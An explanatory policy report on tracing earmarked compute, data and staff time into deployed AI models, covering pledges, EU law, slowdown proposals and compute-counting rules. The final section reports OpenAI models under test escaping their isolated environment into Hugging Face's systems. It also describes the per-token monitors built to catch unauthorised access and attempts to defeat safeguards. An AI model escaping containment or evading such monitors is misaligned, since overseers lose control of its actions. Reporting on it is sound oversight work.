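# Tracing Restricted Compute, Data and Staff Time into Deployed AI Models

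## What does it mean to trace a resource into a deployed model?

Some of the resources that artificial intelligence (AI) developers hold come with restrictions on their use. A regulator may exempt a group of chips from a limit on condition that the developer uses them for safety research, or a publisher may license its texts only for research. Tracing such a resource means finding out whether it helped produce a deployed model, which is a trained model in use outside the research that produced it. The model's users may be paying customers or the developer's own staff.

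A finished model is a very large set of numbers, with no readable record of what went into it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, judges current techniques for examining a model's inner workings inadequate for proving anything reliably to another party. But it counts the allocation of computing power and the origin of training data among the things that outsiders can verify now or soon. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) instead lists the verification of training data and of computing workloads as unsolved problems. Both views can be right, because some checks work in easy cases and fail in hard ones. How hard a case is depends on what one means by a resource "ending up in" a model.

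### How a model is made

This report covers three inputs. Compute is the computing work that AI chips do, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) or chip-hours. Data is the text, images and other material from which a model learns. Staff time is the time people spend choosing experiments, writing code and labeling examples. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that chips and staff were the two biggest expenses for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, at tens of millions of dollars each.

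Researchers begin work on a new model by testing ideas on small models. They discard most of the ideas and try the others at larger scale. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on research and development compute with the estimated cost of the training runs that produced their released models. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, generating synthetic data, and models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending, not FLOP, and have wide error bars, but the final runs were a minority of spending at all three companies, which differ greatly in size.

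An individual experiment can still use very little compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an investigation by Barnett of the technical innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett found that developers had arrived at around half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, provide.

Data preparation comes next, although the stages overlap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey with more than 100 expert contributors, describes how developers and data workers collect raw material, remove duplicates and harmful content, and put the rest into a form a model can learn from. This can take a lot of labour, and it involves many decisions about what to keep. Dropping a document affects the model even though nothing from the document ends up in it.

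In pre-training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of this material. The model makes predictions, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, to reduce the errors. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the same survey, and most of the data enters the model at this stage. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't specialized for any particular task.

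Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers train it further on chosen examples, or reward good answers and penalise bad ones. This stage needs less compute than pre-training and much more human labour, although artificial data, some of it generated by other models, is replacing part of that labour.

During post-training, developers test the model, change the training and test again until they are satisfied with the results. The test questions should never enter the training data, but the people who write them still influence the model, because developers use the test results to decide what to change.

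To deploy a model, the developer combines it with other software, such as a chat window, filters and web access, and makes it available to users. ChatGPT, for example, is a product built around several models, including GPT-5. Developers also collect feedback and often fine-tune a model after deployment, which changes its weights, so a dataset that wasn't used to train the March version may have been used to train the June version. Tracing a resource into a deployed model therefore requires specifying the version.

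### Restricted, exempted and designated resources

An earmarked resource is any compute, data or staff time with a rule or promise limiting its use. The form of the limit affects what a tracer needs to find.

A restricted resource is one that the developer is not allowed to use for a given purpose. The standard example is a dataset whose licence allows research but forbids commercial use. If the dataset went into a commercial model, the developer broke the licence, whatever else it did with the data.

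A general limit does not apply to an exempted resource as long as the resource serves a permitted purpose. Suppose a law applies only to models whose development took more than a certain amount of compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose letting developers leave out of the count any work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, such as testing a model for threats to national security. The exemption would not cover work that also makes the model more capable. They admit that the line between the two is often unclear, and they would require an auditable justification for each exempted activity.

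A designated resource is one that the developer has promised to use for a particular purpose. In 2023, for example, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI (making such systems act as people intend). The main question for a designated resource is whether it was used for the promised purpose at all. Finding it in a commercial product is a reason for suspicion, but it is weaker evidence of misuse than it would be for a restricted dataset, because good safety research may be meant to improve products.

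### Three senses of "ending up in" a model

The plainest sense is direct use, meaning that the resource was used to produce the deployed model's weights. Examples include a chip that ran part of the pre-training, a text in the training data, and an hour an engineer spent keeping the run going.

In an indirect contribution, the resource produces a finding, a tool, a dataset or another model, which then shapes the deployed model. For example, OpenAI used human judgements to fine-tune its InstructGPT language models, and in January 2022 it announced that they were now the default for customers of its API. OpenAI described this as the first time it had applied its alignment research, by then several years old, to its product. The people it employed to compare answers preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Much of the early research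 supplied the method for InstructGPT but none of its weights.

Displacement is harder to see because the restricted resource need never be used on the deployed model or anything connected with it. It does work that unrestricted resources would otherwise have done, which frees them for the deployed model. This can happen wherever chips are interchangeable. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its compute in its registration statement as "a single, fungible pool" serving research, model development, customers and internal use (quoted in Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*).

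The three senses can give different answers for the same facts. Suppose a safety team has 500 exempted chips for two weeks, or 168,000 chip-hours, to study why models learn to flatter their users. It trains a few dozen small models, finds that one type of web page is the main cause, and notices that removing those pages also makes training cheaper. It writes up the result and deletes the small models. A month later, the product team reads the write-up, applies the same filter to its own data, and trains a commercial model on unrestricted chips.

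The commercial model made no direct use of the exempted chips, since none of them computed any part of its weights. They did contribute indirectly, because the model learned from different and better text than it would otherwise have had. Displacement depends on what the product team had planned, and perhaps neither team wrote that down. The safety team's work released up to 168,000 chip-hours for other uses if the product team had planned the same experiments and cancelled them on reading the result, but none if the product team had never thought of the question.

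This developer would therefore comply with a rule that forbids using exempted chips to train commercial models, but would breach a rule that forbids commercial models to benefit from them. More evidence about the chips would not resolve this difference, so the drafters of a rule have to choose which of the two they mean before any tracing begins.

### Logs, attestations and inferred flows

There are three kinds of evidence about where a resource went. One is a log, which is a record of jobs, data access, code changes or hours worked that the developer's or its cloud provider's systems make. Logs are usually better at showing that a job ran than at showing what it was for. For example, Gan notes that Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety is based on best-effort labels for a single week.

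An attestation is a statement about a computation or activity, signed by a person or by hardware. Scher suggests requiring five or more employees in different divisions to each sign a statement that no prohibited research is under way. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes attestation by hardware, in which signed receipts record the workloads that chips have run. A complete set of receipts can support a claim about what the chips did not do.

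An inferred flow is an estimate of where a resource went, based on totals, outputs or a model's behaviour because no direct record is available. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used this method to estimate how OpenAI divided its 2024 compute spending. It took the totals from press reports, estimated the cost of the released models' final training runs, and assigned the remainder to other research and development. The method needs no cooperation from the developer, but errors in the inputs carry over into the estimate. In this case, the press reports relied on company projections for the last quarter of the year.

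### A fictional developer

No real company publishes a full enough account of its resources for a worked example. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that even Anthropic's long registration statement does not disclose how the company decides the split between training, research and serving customers. The figures below therefore describe an invented company, which releases a new commercial model soon after the quarter ends.

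| Resource, over a 90-day quarter | Total | Earmarked part | Type of earmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 2,000 | Exempted, for safety research |
| Chip-hours | 21.6 million | 4.32 million | Exempted, for safety research |
| Compute at peak speed | 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Exempted, for safety research |
| Research staff | 50 | 10 | Designated to safety |
| Training text | Several collections | One collection | Restricted to research |

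Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, close to that of a real H100. A 90-day quarter has 7,776,000 seconds, so the capacity of 10,000 chips is about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP (10,000 × 10^15 × 7,776,000). The exempted fifth is large compared with the 6% that Anthropic reported, but it matches the proportion in OpenAI's pledge.

No developer gets the full capacity out of its chips, because they sit idle until data arrives or other chips finish their work. The share of peak speed that a workload achieves is called its utilisation. For pre-training, Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15% to 35% on the H800, a chip with the H100's peak speed but slower memory and connections. At those rates, the whole cluster would deliver between 1.2 and 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in the quarter, which is within Epoch AI's range for training GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024. The 2,000 exempted chips would deliver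 between 2.3 and 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is within the range for GPT-4o mini, the smaller model that OpenAI sold alongside GPT-4o.

The exempted chips could therefore train a saleable model on their own, and a run of that size would be hard to miss in competently kept records. An experiment on eight chips would occupy only 0.08% of the cluster, but it could still produce the idea that makes the commercial model work.

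## Which rules and promises depend on knowing where resources went?

Limits on where resources may go appear in company promises, European law and data licences. Several proposals to slow AI development would add stricter ones. Most of these limits leave so much undefined that someone tracing resources wouldn't know what to look for, and better records alone would not fix that.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute

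On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for work on aligning superintelligence.

The words "to date" limit the pledge to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The South China Morning Post left them out, which made the pledge look like a fifth of everything OpenAI would secure by 2027. Leike also omitted the limit when he wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The announcement also doesn't define "secured", which could mean chips OpenAI owned, chips it rented, or chips a supplier had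 agreed to deliver later.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an article for Fortune, cited half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work. They disagreed about when the trouble began, but agreed that the team's share of compute was always far below 20%. They said that OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, that researchers could ask for more in between, and that managers routinely turned the team down. When Leike resigned, he also wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

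One of these people said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant "20% each year for four years" or "5% a year for four years". It could also have meant 1% or 2% for three years, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

These readings differ greatly, and the difference matters more as the company grows. Suppose a developer makes the same pledge when it has 10,000 chips, and has 100,000 by the fourth year. A fifth of the original fleet is 2,000 chips. Under the first reading, the developer sets aside 2,000 chips every year. Under the second, it owes 2,000 chip-years in total, or 500 a year if it spreads them evenly. If it delivers late, it might provide 100 chips a year for three years and 1,700 in the fourth. The last column shows the promise many people thought they had heard, which was a fifth of the chips the developer has at the time.

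| Year | Chips in total | "20% each year" | "5% a year" | Mostly in year four | A fifth of the current total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,000 (20%) | 500 (5%) | 100 (1%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| 2 | 20,000 | 2,000 (10%) | 500 (2.5%) | 100 (0.5%) | 4,000 (20%) |
| 3 | 50,000 | 2,000 (4%) | 500 (1%) | 100 (0.2%) | 10,000 (20%) |
| 4 | 100,000 | 2,000 (2%) | 500 (0.5%) | 1,700 (1.7%) | 20,000 (20%) |
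| Chip-years over four years | 180,000 | 8,000 (4.4%) | 2,000 (1.1%) | 2,000 (1.1%) | 36,000 (20%) |

Safety research would get 18 times as much compute under the most generous reading as under the least generous. By the fourth year, even a developer that kept all 2,000 chips on the promised work would be using only 2% of its fleet for it. The work's share of total FLOP would be smaller still, because newer chips are faster.

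OpenAI's growth has been very large, though it is hard to quantify. In a later letter to the company, Senator Elizabeth Warren listed OpenAI's commitments to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, $300 billion from Oracle, and at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from Nvidia. A pledge limited to OpenAI's compute as of July 2023 does not cover these purchases.

If OpenAI may deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, nobody can show before July 2027 that it has broken the pledge, even if it has delivered almost nothing.

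The intended recipient of the compute is also disputed. In a US Senate (2024) letter, five senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage it was giving to safety research. The company's chief strategy officer replied that it would keep its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Chief executive Sam Altman then posted that the commitment was to safety efforts "across the entire company", as reported in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024).

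The original announcement supports part of this. Sutskever and Leike called the new team OpenAI's main bet in basic research, but they expected many teams to contribute. The pledge therefore covered a subject, and any team's compute spent on it should count. But they also wrote that the new team's work was in addition to existing work to make ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse and bias. Altman's version seems to let OpenAI count that existing work too, which makes the promise much easier to keep.

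Kahn's sources could describe only one team, so their account is good evidence that Superalignment was short of compute, but it cannot show how much compute other teams spent on aligning superintelligence. Settling that would require a record of OpenAI's compute use since July 2023, sorted by purpose, and a decision about which safety work counts as aligning superintelligence. OpenAI's pledge did not include a promise to publish either. Finding that the pledged compute had been used for a commercial product would not prove a breach, because Sutskever and Leike expected the work to extend from developing new methods to "scaling them up to deployment".

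### Research exclusions in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems and models that companies sell or put to use, and it exempts most research. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service. Both provisions exempt an activity, along with the compute, data and staff time used for it.

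A developer that puts a previously exempt model on the market loses the exclusion for that model. It must then meet the duties that apply to a marketed model, though it doesn't have to retrain the model or throw away what it learned. For general-purpose models, these duties include documenting the training data and the compute used for training. The developer may therefore have to account for a period in which it had less reason to keep careful records. The exclusions also leave it unclear what applies when a company never markets a research model but uses its output to train a commercial one.

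The boundary between research and use is hardest to find when a model never leaves the company. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) point out that Article 3(11) of the EU AI Act counts a provider's "own use" as putting a system into service, so an internal model that does real work should fall under the Act. But the company can call the same work research and development, and scholars they quote found that research exemptions like the Act's do not clearly exclude commercial research.

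An exempt model can make a large indirect contribution to a regulated one. Suppose a coding model used only by a company's own engineers writes much of the software for training the company's next commercial model. The engineers are testing the coding model and also relying on it. This is close to current practice, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude".

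Kwon and Casper add that internal models have no release date to mark the end of the research phase. Engineers can keep fine-tuning them and connecting them to other systems. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models partly addresses this, because companies that sign it must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life. But each company decides for itself whether a change is significant enough to require a new assessment, and it must produce detailed assessments of a model's capabilities only when it releases the model externally.

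American lawmakers have tried to cover internal use more directly. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both address it and require quarterly summaries, but they leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined, and neither provides for independent checks of the summaries. A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. It would let regulators ask for code, training data and weights, which are much better evidence for tracing resources than a summary. But regulators would first have to know which company to ask, and they would have little reason to ask about a model used only internally.

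This argument is based on the wording of the laws, and a court or regulator could read "own use" broadly enough to cover the coding model. Until one does, a company has to decide when its research has ended, and it has a commercial interest in choosing a later date.

### Data and computers reserved for research

European copyright law makes a similar distinction for data. The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining (analysing large amounts of material by computer). The first lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. The second is open to anyone, including companies, but copyright owners can opt out.

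Under the research exception, a university may copy an article for research when a company may not, even if both have paid for access. If the company obtains the university's copies and trains a commercial model on them, it has directly used restricted data, and the exception does not protect it. The case is less clear if the company obtains only a model that the university trained on the copies, because the exception covers the university's copying and research but has no express rule about the resulting model. A publisher can close this gap with a research-only licence that names trained models and their outputs, but a licence that only forbids "commercial use" leaves the parties to argue about what counts as use.

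Public research computers can also come with conditions. The US Department of Energy, for instance, generally lets outside researchers use its facilities for free if they intend to publish their results, and charges the full cost for proprietary work. An indirect contribution to a commercial model doesn't breach these terms, because anyone may read and use the published results. A tracer would have to rule out that a company kept the results to itself, or used the weights of a publicly funded model in its product without paying.

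### Work that a slowdown would still permit

If an agreement bans most large training runs but permits a few kinds, developers have a reason to present their work as one of the permitted kinds. The most detailed draft of such an agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants to halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely.

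The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval. An international technical body could make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considered safe, subject to a veto by the United States or China. Some of these exceptions could allow runs above the ban's limits.

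An exception like this can free a lot of compute. The fictional developer's 2,000 exempted chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in 17 to 39 days, depending on utilisation. Unless the exception had its own ceiling, the developer could train a model well beyond the general limit within a quarter.

The draft also requires far more evidence than any of the laws and promises described so far. Before a run above 10^22 FLOP, the technical body would receive all the training code and data, and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the code used only techniques on a whitelist, and would have to agree in writing before training began. The technical body could later ask for copies of the model at different stages. This would probably be enough to establish what was used directly in a declared run.

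The draft separately restricts research on much better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips and ways to make them. A division of the technical body would classify such research as either banned or controlled, and controlled research could continue under monitoring. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would stay unrestricted as long as it did not advance general capabilities. Scher and colleagues leave the division to set the exact boundaries, which will often be difficult because a more efficient way to train a medical model may well work for any model.

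The whitelist would give inspectors some evidence about research they never saw. If a developer's code contained a method that wasn't on the list, someone must have invented it, and the drafters would treat this as a sign of restricted research. But a team could also use banned experiments to find out which approved technique works best, or which settings to use. The resulting code would contain no unlisted methods, so an inspector would have no reason to object to it.

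Chip monitoring would not close this gap either. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and around half of the innovations that Barnett examined needed less than half that capacity. The draft therefore also relies on interviews with researchers and on whistleblowers.

Their reason for restricting research is that better methods undermine a limit on compute. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After two more years of such progress, a training run at the legal limit would achieve what takes nine times as much compute today. A single invention can save more than a year of average progress does. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Permitted safety research would also weaken the limit if it reduced the compute needed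 for training, whatever the researchers intended.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that their plan would give up useful AI capabilities and could expose sensitive information to inspectors. Critics may also fear that governments would abuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues respond that a privately controlled superintelligence would concentrate power far more, and that shared control and narrow legal authority could limit abuse. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the plan despite its drawbacks. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller, or doubts that governments would give up their new powers, has good reason to reject it.

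*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes defining permitted work partly by its effect. Governments could limit post-training but still allow work that makes models harder to manipulate or less likely to misbehave, as long as it does not greatly increase their capabilities. They could also allow narrow scientific uses, such as in medicine. The commentary credits its central idea, whole-lab inspection, to Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety.

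American and Chinese inspectors would read work logs, code, messages and records of chip use inside each other's leading companies. They would also test models before and after post-training, and look at which skills the training data was meant to teach. These checks would provide useful evidence by comparing the developer's stated purpose with the result. But the commentary does not define a "large" increase in capabilities. Testing one model also cannot show how the same method would affect another. Training that makes a small model slightly more capable could make a much larger one considerably more capable.

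Sceptics of such agreements argue that inspections would expose trade secrets, and that technology for checking chips without revealing those secrets isn't yet robust. A government could fake the workloads on its chips, for example. AI Frontiers replies that human inspectors could start work now, and that companies already leak so many secrets through staff turnover and espionage that inspections would change little. The first point is persuasive for large training runs, which are hard to conceal from someone who can read the logs and question the staff. The second is weaker, because a company that loses some secrets to spies may still object to giving a rival's inspectors all of them.

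The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes a milder plan. It was responding to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare ways to "pace" automated AI research, meaning research that AI systems carry out themselves. IFP suggests setting thresholds for the kinds of automated research that pose severe risks. If companies crossed one, the government would encourage them to move compute and staff to other work, such as running existing models for more customers, building new applications, or doing research that makes AI safer or society more resilient. The moved compute and staff would become designated resources.

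IFP argues that this could reduce the danger without giving up the benefits of AI, and that governments without a plan might respond to a crisis with cruder measures such as a ban on data centres. It also takes seriously the case against slowing down, since more advanced AI could bring economic growth and new cures for diseases. It does not claim that the risks already justify moving resources, and it leaves open which activities should count and whether the government should influence where they go.

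IFP's plan would require rather little evidence. IFP wants companies to publish how they divide their compute between pre-training, several kinds of post-training, other research and commercial use, but recommends against making this a legal duty. Even a complete breakdown would not show whether compute had moved to safety, because these categories describe stages of work, and the same kind of post-training can teach a model to write better code or to stop deceiving its users.

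Moving compute to customers is easier to measure, but the measurement needs a baseline. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips when it crosses a threshold, with 4,000 serving customers and 6,000 used for research. A year later, it has 6,000 chips serving customers and reports a 50% increase, as the government wanted. If it also bought 10,000 chips during the year, the number used for research has grown from 6,000 to 14,000.

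## What should count as a contribution to a deployed model?

Almost everything an AI company does has some influence on its next model, so anyone tracing restricted resources has to decide which influences to count. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, estimates of "training compute" usually cover only the final pre-training run, leaving out the test runs before it and the fine-tuning after it. By Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI, counting all research and development would include about ten times as much compute spending as counting only the final runs.

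Most existing boundaries were drawn to decide which models are large enough to regulate, not to check what happened to an exempted chip. The EU AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so could pose systemic risks, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The rules for calculating training compute are still a good starting point for tracing, because they specify in some detail which work belongs to a model.

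### Three sets of counting rules

Casper and colleagues draw the widest boundary. The first of their seven principles is to count all the money and compute a project has used. They exempt open resources that already existed, such as a public dataset, and activities done only to reduce risks to society. Their remaining principles are that regulators should accept reasonable estimates, require itemised reports, set independent thresholds for cost and compute, and update the thresholds and standards regularly.

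Itemised reports would help a tracer most. If a report lists experiments, data preparation and training runs separately, readers can later decide for themselves which to count, instead of relying on a single total that reflects someone else's decision.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose founders include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sets a much tighter limit in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. It treats compute as a stand-in for a model's capabilities, so it leaves out operations that don't make the finished model more capable.

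One result is that discarded branches don't count. Developers often train several versions of a model and abandon all but one, and the Forum reasons that information from the abandoned ones "is not explicitly included in the final model". Casper and colleagues argue that exclusions like this create loopholes. A team that made one attempt and a team that made twenty can produce equally capable models, so counting every attempt makes compute a worse guide to capability. But the second team chose its model by comparing it with the other nineteen, and a tracer who ignores those runs could miss most of the places where exempted chips helped.

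The Forum also leaves out recomputation. During training, a developer can save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. This doesn't improve the model, but it can add a lot of compute. Training a large language model of the usual design takes about 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. About a third of these operations are for making predictions, and the rest are for working out how to adjust the weights.

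Suppose the fictional developer trains a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. Recalculating all the intermediate results once adds another 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total of 1.2 × 10^25 is over the threshold. Excluding recomputation is reasonable for estimating capability but a mistake for tracing, because an exempted chip used for a week of recomputation was still used that week to train the commercial model.

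The European Commission (2025) took a position between these in its July guidelines on general-purpose models. For most such models, only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates" counts, which is close to direct use. But to decide whether a model poses systemic risk, a developer must generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some listed exceptions. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) had likewise recommended counting by default, with specific exclusions, in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre.

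The guidelines are strictest about synthetic data, which is training material generated by a model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. Developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset, so one objection is that the compute spent generating it is a poor indicator of the data that ends up in training. The Commission answers that the developer needed all 100 samples to find the best 10. But a failed experiment in generating data doesn't count if the developer discards the results. The guidelines therefore treat a developer that keeps one sample in 100 differently from one that keeps none, even if both learned the same amount.

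Synthetic data that anyone can access doesn't count either, since a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public material. This leaves a gap in tracking earmarked compute. A safety team could generate a dataset on exempted chips and publish it, and the company's product team could then download it and use it directly in the commercial model. As the guidelines are worded, the compute used to generate that data would not count toward the total.

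The guidelines also exclude the compute used to train teacher models, whose outputs other models learn from in distillation. Of a teacher's compute, they count only what it uses to produce private training data. Casper and colleagues credited the Commission with counting teacher training, but they relied on a consultation draft, and the final text changed this. The exclusion matters because the best distilled models can match ordinary ones with 60% less compute, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025).

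| Activity | Casper and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission, for systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded branches | Count | Don't count | Don't count if only people learned from them |
| Recomputation | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts | No specific rule | Counts, including discarded samples |
| Training a teacher model | Counts, unless the teacher was already open | No specific rule | Doesn't count |
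| Safety evaluations | Don't count if done only to reduce risks to society | No specific rule | Don't count if purely diagnostic |

None of these rule sets would be enough to trace an earmarked resource. Even Casper and colleagues leave out safety work, which is what exempted chips are supposed to be used for.

### The compute causal graph

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, has proposed a boundary based on cause and effect instead of a list of activities. In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he defines the "compute causal graph" of a model's output as all the digital computations that could have changed the output if their results had been different. This includes the computations used to produce the training data and, if another AI model wrote some of that data, the computations used to train that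 model. He assumes that an earlier computation mattered unless there is a clear reason to think it didn't.

Without limits, the graph would go back through much of the history of computing, so Aguirre stops it wherever a person has significantly changed the input. He also leaves out trial models that people discarded on their own judgement.

Whether these limits work depends on how a company makes its decisions. For example, the safety team used 168,000 exempted chip-hours to study flattery, and its finding led the product team to filter its web pages. A different finding would have led to a different filter, so the experiments could have changed the commercial model. But people read the write-up and built the filter, so the graph arguably stops there. If an AI agent had done both, all 168,000 chip-hours would count.

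Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share, perhaps all, of AI research by the time any international agreement to halt progress takes effect. More and more of a company's experiments would then fall inside the graph, although they might be no different from today's.

The same problem affects discarded trials. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a small model, using 10^23 FLOP for each. If an engineer looks at the results and picks one, the graph includes only that version's 10^23 FLOP. If a script picks the version with the highest score, the graph includes all 20 runs, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP, because each run could have changed the outcome and no human judgement intervened. An auditor would need to know who or what made the choice, and that would be unclear if an engineer approved the script's choice without reviewing it.

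Public data is even harder to account for. Suppose the training data for the fictional developer's 9 × 10^24 FLOP model included a web page that another company's chatbot wrote and nobody edited. If training the chatbot took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the graph includes all of it, because a computation can't be partly in the graph. The developer's model now has a training compute of 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP, 85% of which another company used. In practice, nobody can calculate this figure, because nobody knows which web pages came from which chatbot.

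The graph is therefore useful as a definition, but it needs firmer limits before anyone can audit it. Tracing could sensibly stop at public data, as long as a company could not avoid it by publishing its own earmarked work before using it.

Tracing an earmarked resource is also easier than calculating a model's total compute, because the tracer needs only the part of the graph that starts at that resource. For the fictional developer, that means following the outputs of 2,000 chips and checking whether any reached the commercial model. One path is enough to show a breach of a rule that forbids any benefit, but it doesn't show how large the benefit was.

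### What the work was for and what became of it

Whether work counts under a rule about earmarked resources can depend on what the work was for when people did it (a purpose test) or on what people later did with the results (a use test).

European law contains both a test of purpose and a test of effect. A recital of the AI Act refers to activities "intended to enhance" a model's capabilities, while the European Commission tells developers to count compute that "contributed or will contribute" to them. The two tests give different results when a project fails to improve the model as planned or improves it by accident. The exemption that Casper and colleagues propose for safety work depends on both the work's purpose and its effect on capabilities.

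A purpose test is easier to apply than a use test because an auditor can look at the project plan before the work begins. It is also easier to cheat, since the developer writes the plan. Under a use test, the developer gains little from a misleading label, but a job that didn't count as a contribution in March can become one in June if somebody finds a new use for its results. The developer would therefore have to keep its records for as long as anyone might reuse the work.

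Suppose the fictional developer's product team borrows 200 exempted chips for ten days, or 48,000 chip-hours, to try a faster way of training commercial models. The experiment fails, and the team deletes everything. This is clearly misuse under a purpose test, since the chips were exempted for safety research, but it may be unobjectionable under a use test, because no result was used. However, if the team had been about to try the same method on the full commercial model, and the failure saved it from wasting a month, then the result did influence that model. The only evidence of this might be the abandoned plan.

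The European guidelines would exclude the experiment in either case, because any improvement it made to the model came only through lessons that people learned. That exclusion makes sense for estimating a model's capability, but in a rule on exempted chips it would let the developer use those chips for any commercial experiment that didn't directly produce part of the model.

A safety evaluation that decides whether a model may be released is almost the opposite case. Suppose a developer checks whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon, and won't release the model until it passes. The evaluation is meant to reduce risk, so it can run on exempted chips. But under a broad use test, it contributes to the commercial product, because the company couldn't sell the product without it. That use test seems too broad, because it would forbid the work that the exemption was meant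 to encourage. A better one would count the evaluation as a contribution only if it changed the model's weights or improved its capabilities.

If a model passes an evaluation at the first attempt, the evaluation has neither supplied training data nor guided further training. If the model fails and the developer trains it further on the questions it got wrong, the evaluation has supplied training data and is no longer purely diagnostic. Whether the evaluation counts as a contribution can therefore depend on its result, which the developer doesn't know when assigning the chips. The developer could avoid this uncertainty by running the evaluation on exempted chips and generating any new training data on unrestricted ones, though the evaluation would still have guided the training.

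OpenAI's monitoring system is harder to classify. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped from their isolated environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring it expanded afterwards. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which look for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. If staff can't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the activity.

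OpenAI requires this for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that this uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute (compute for running models to produce outputs) that it monitors. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, this is not 20% of OpenAI's total compute, and the company has not disclosed what share of that total it monitors.

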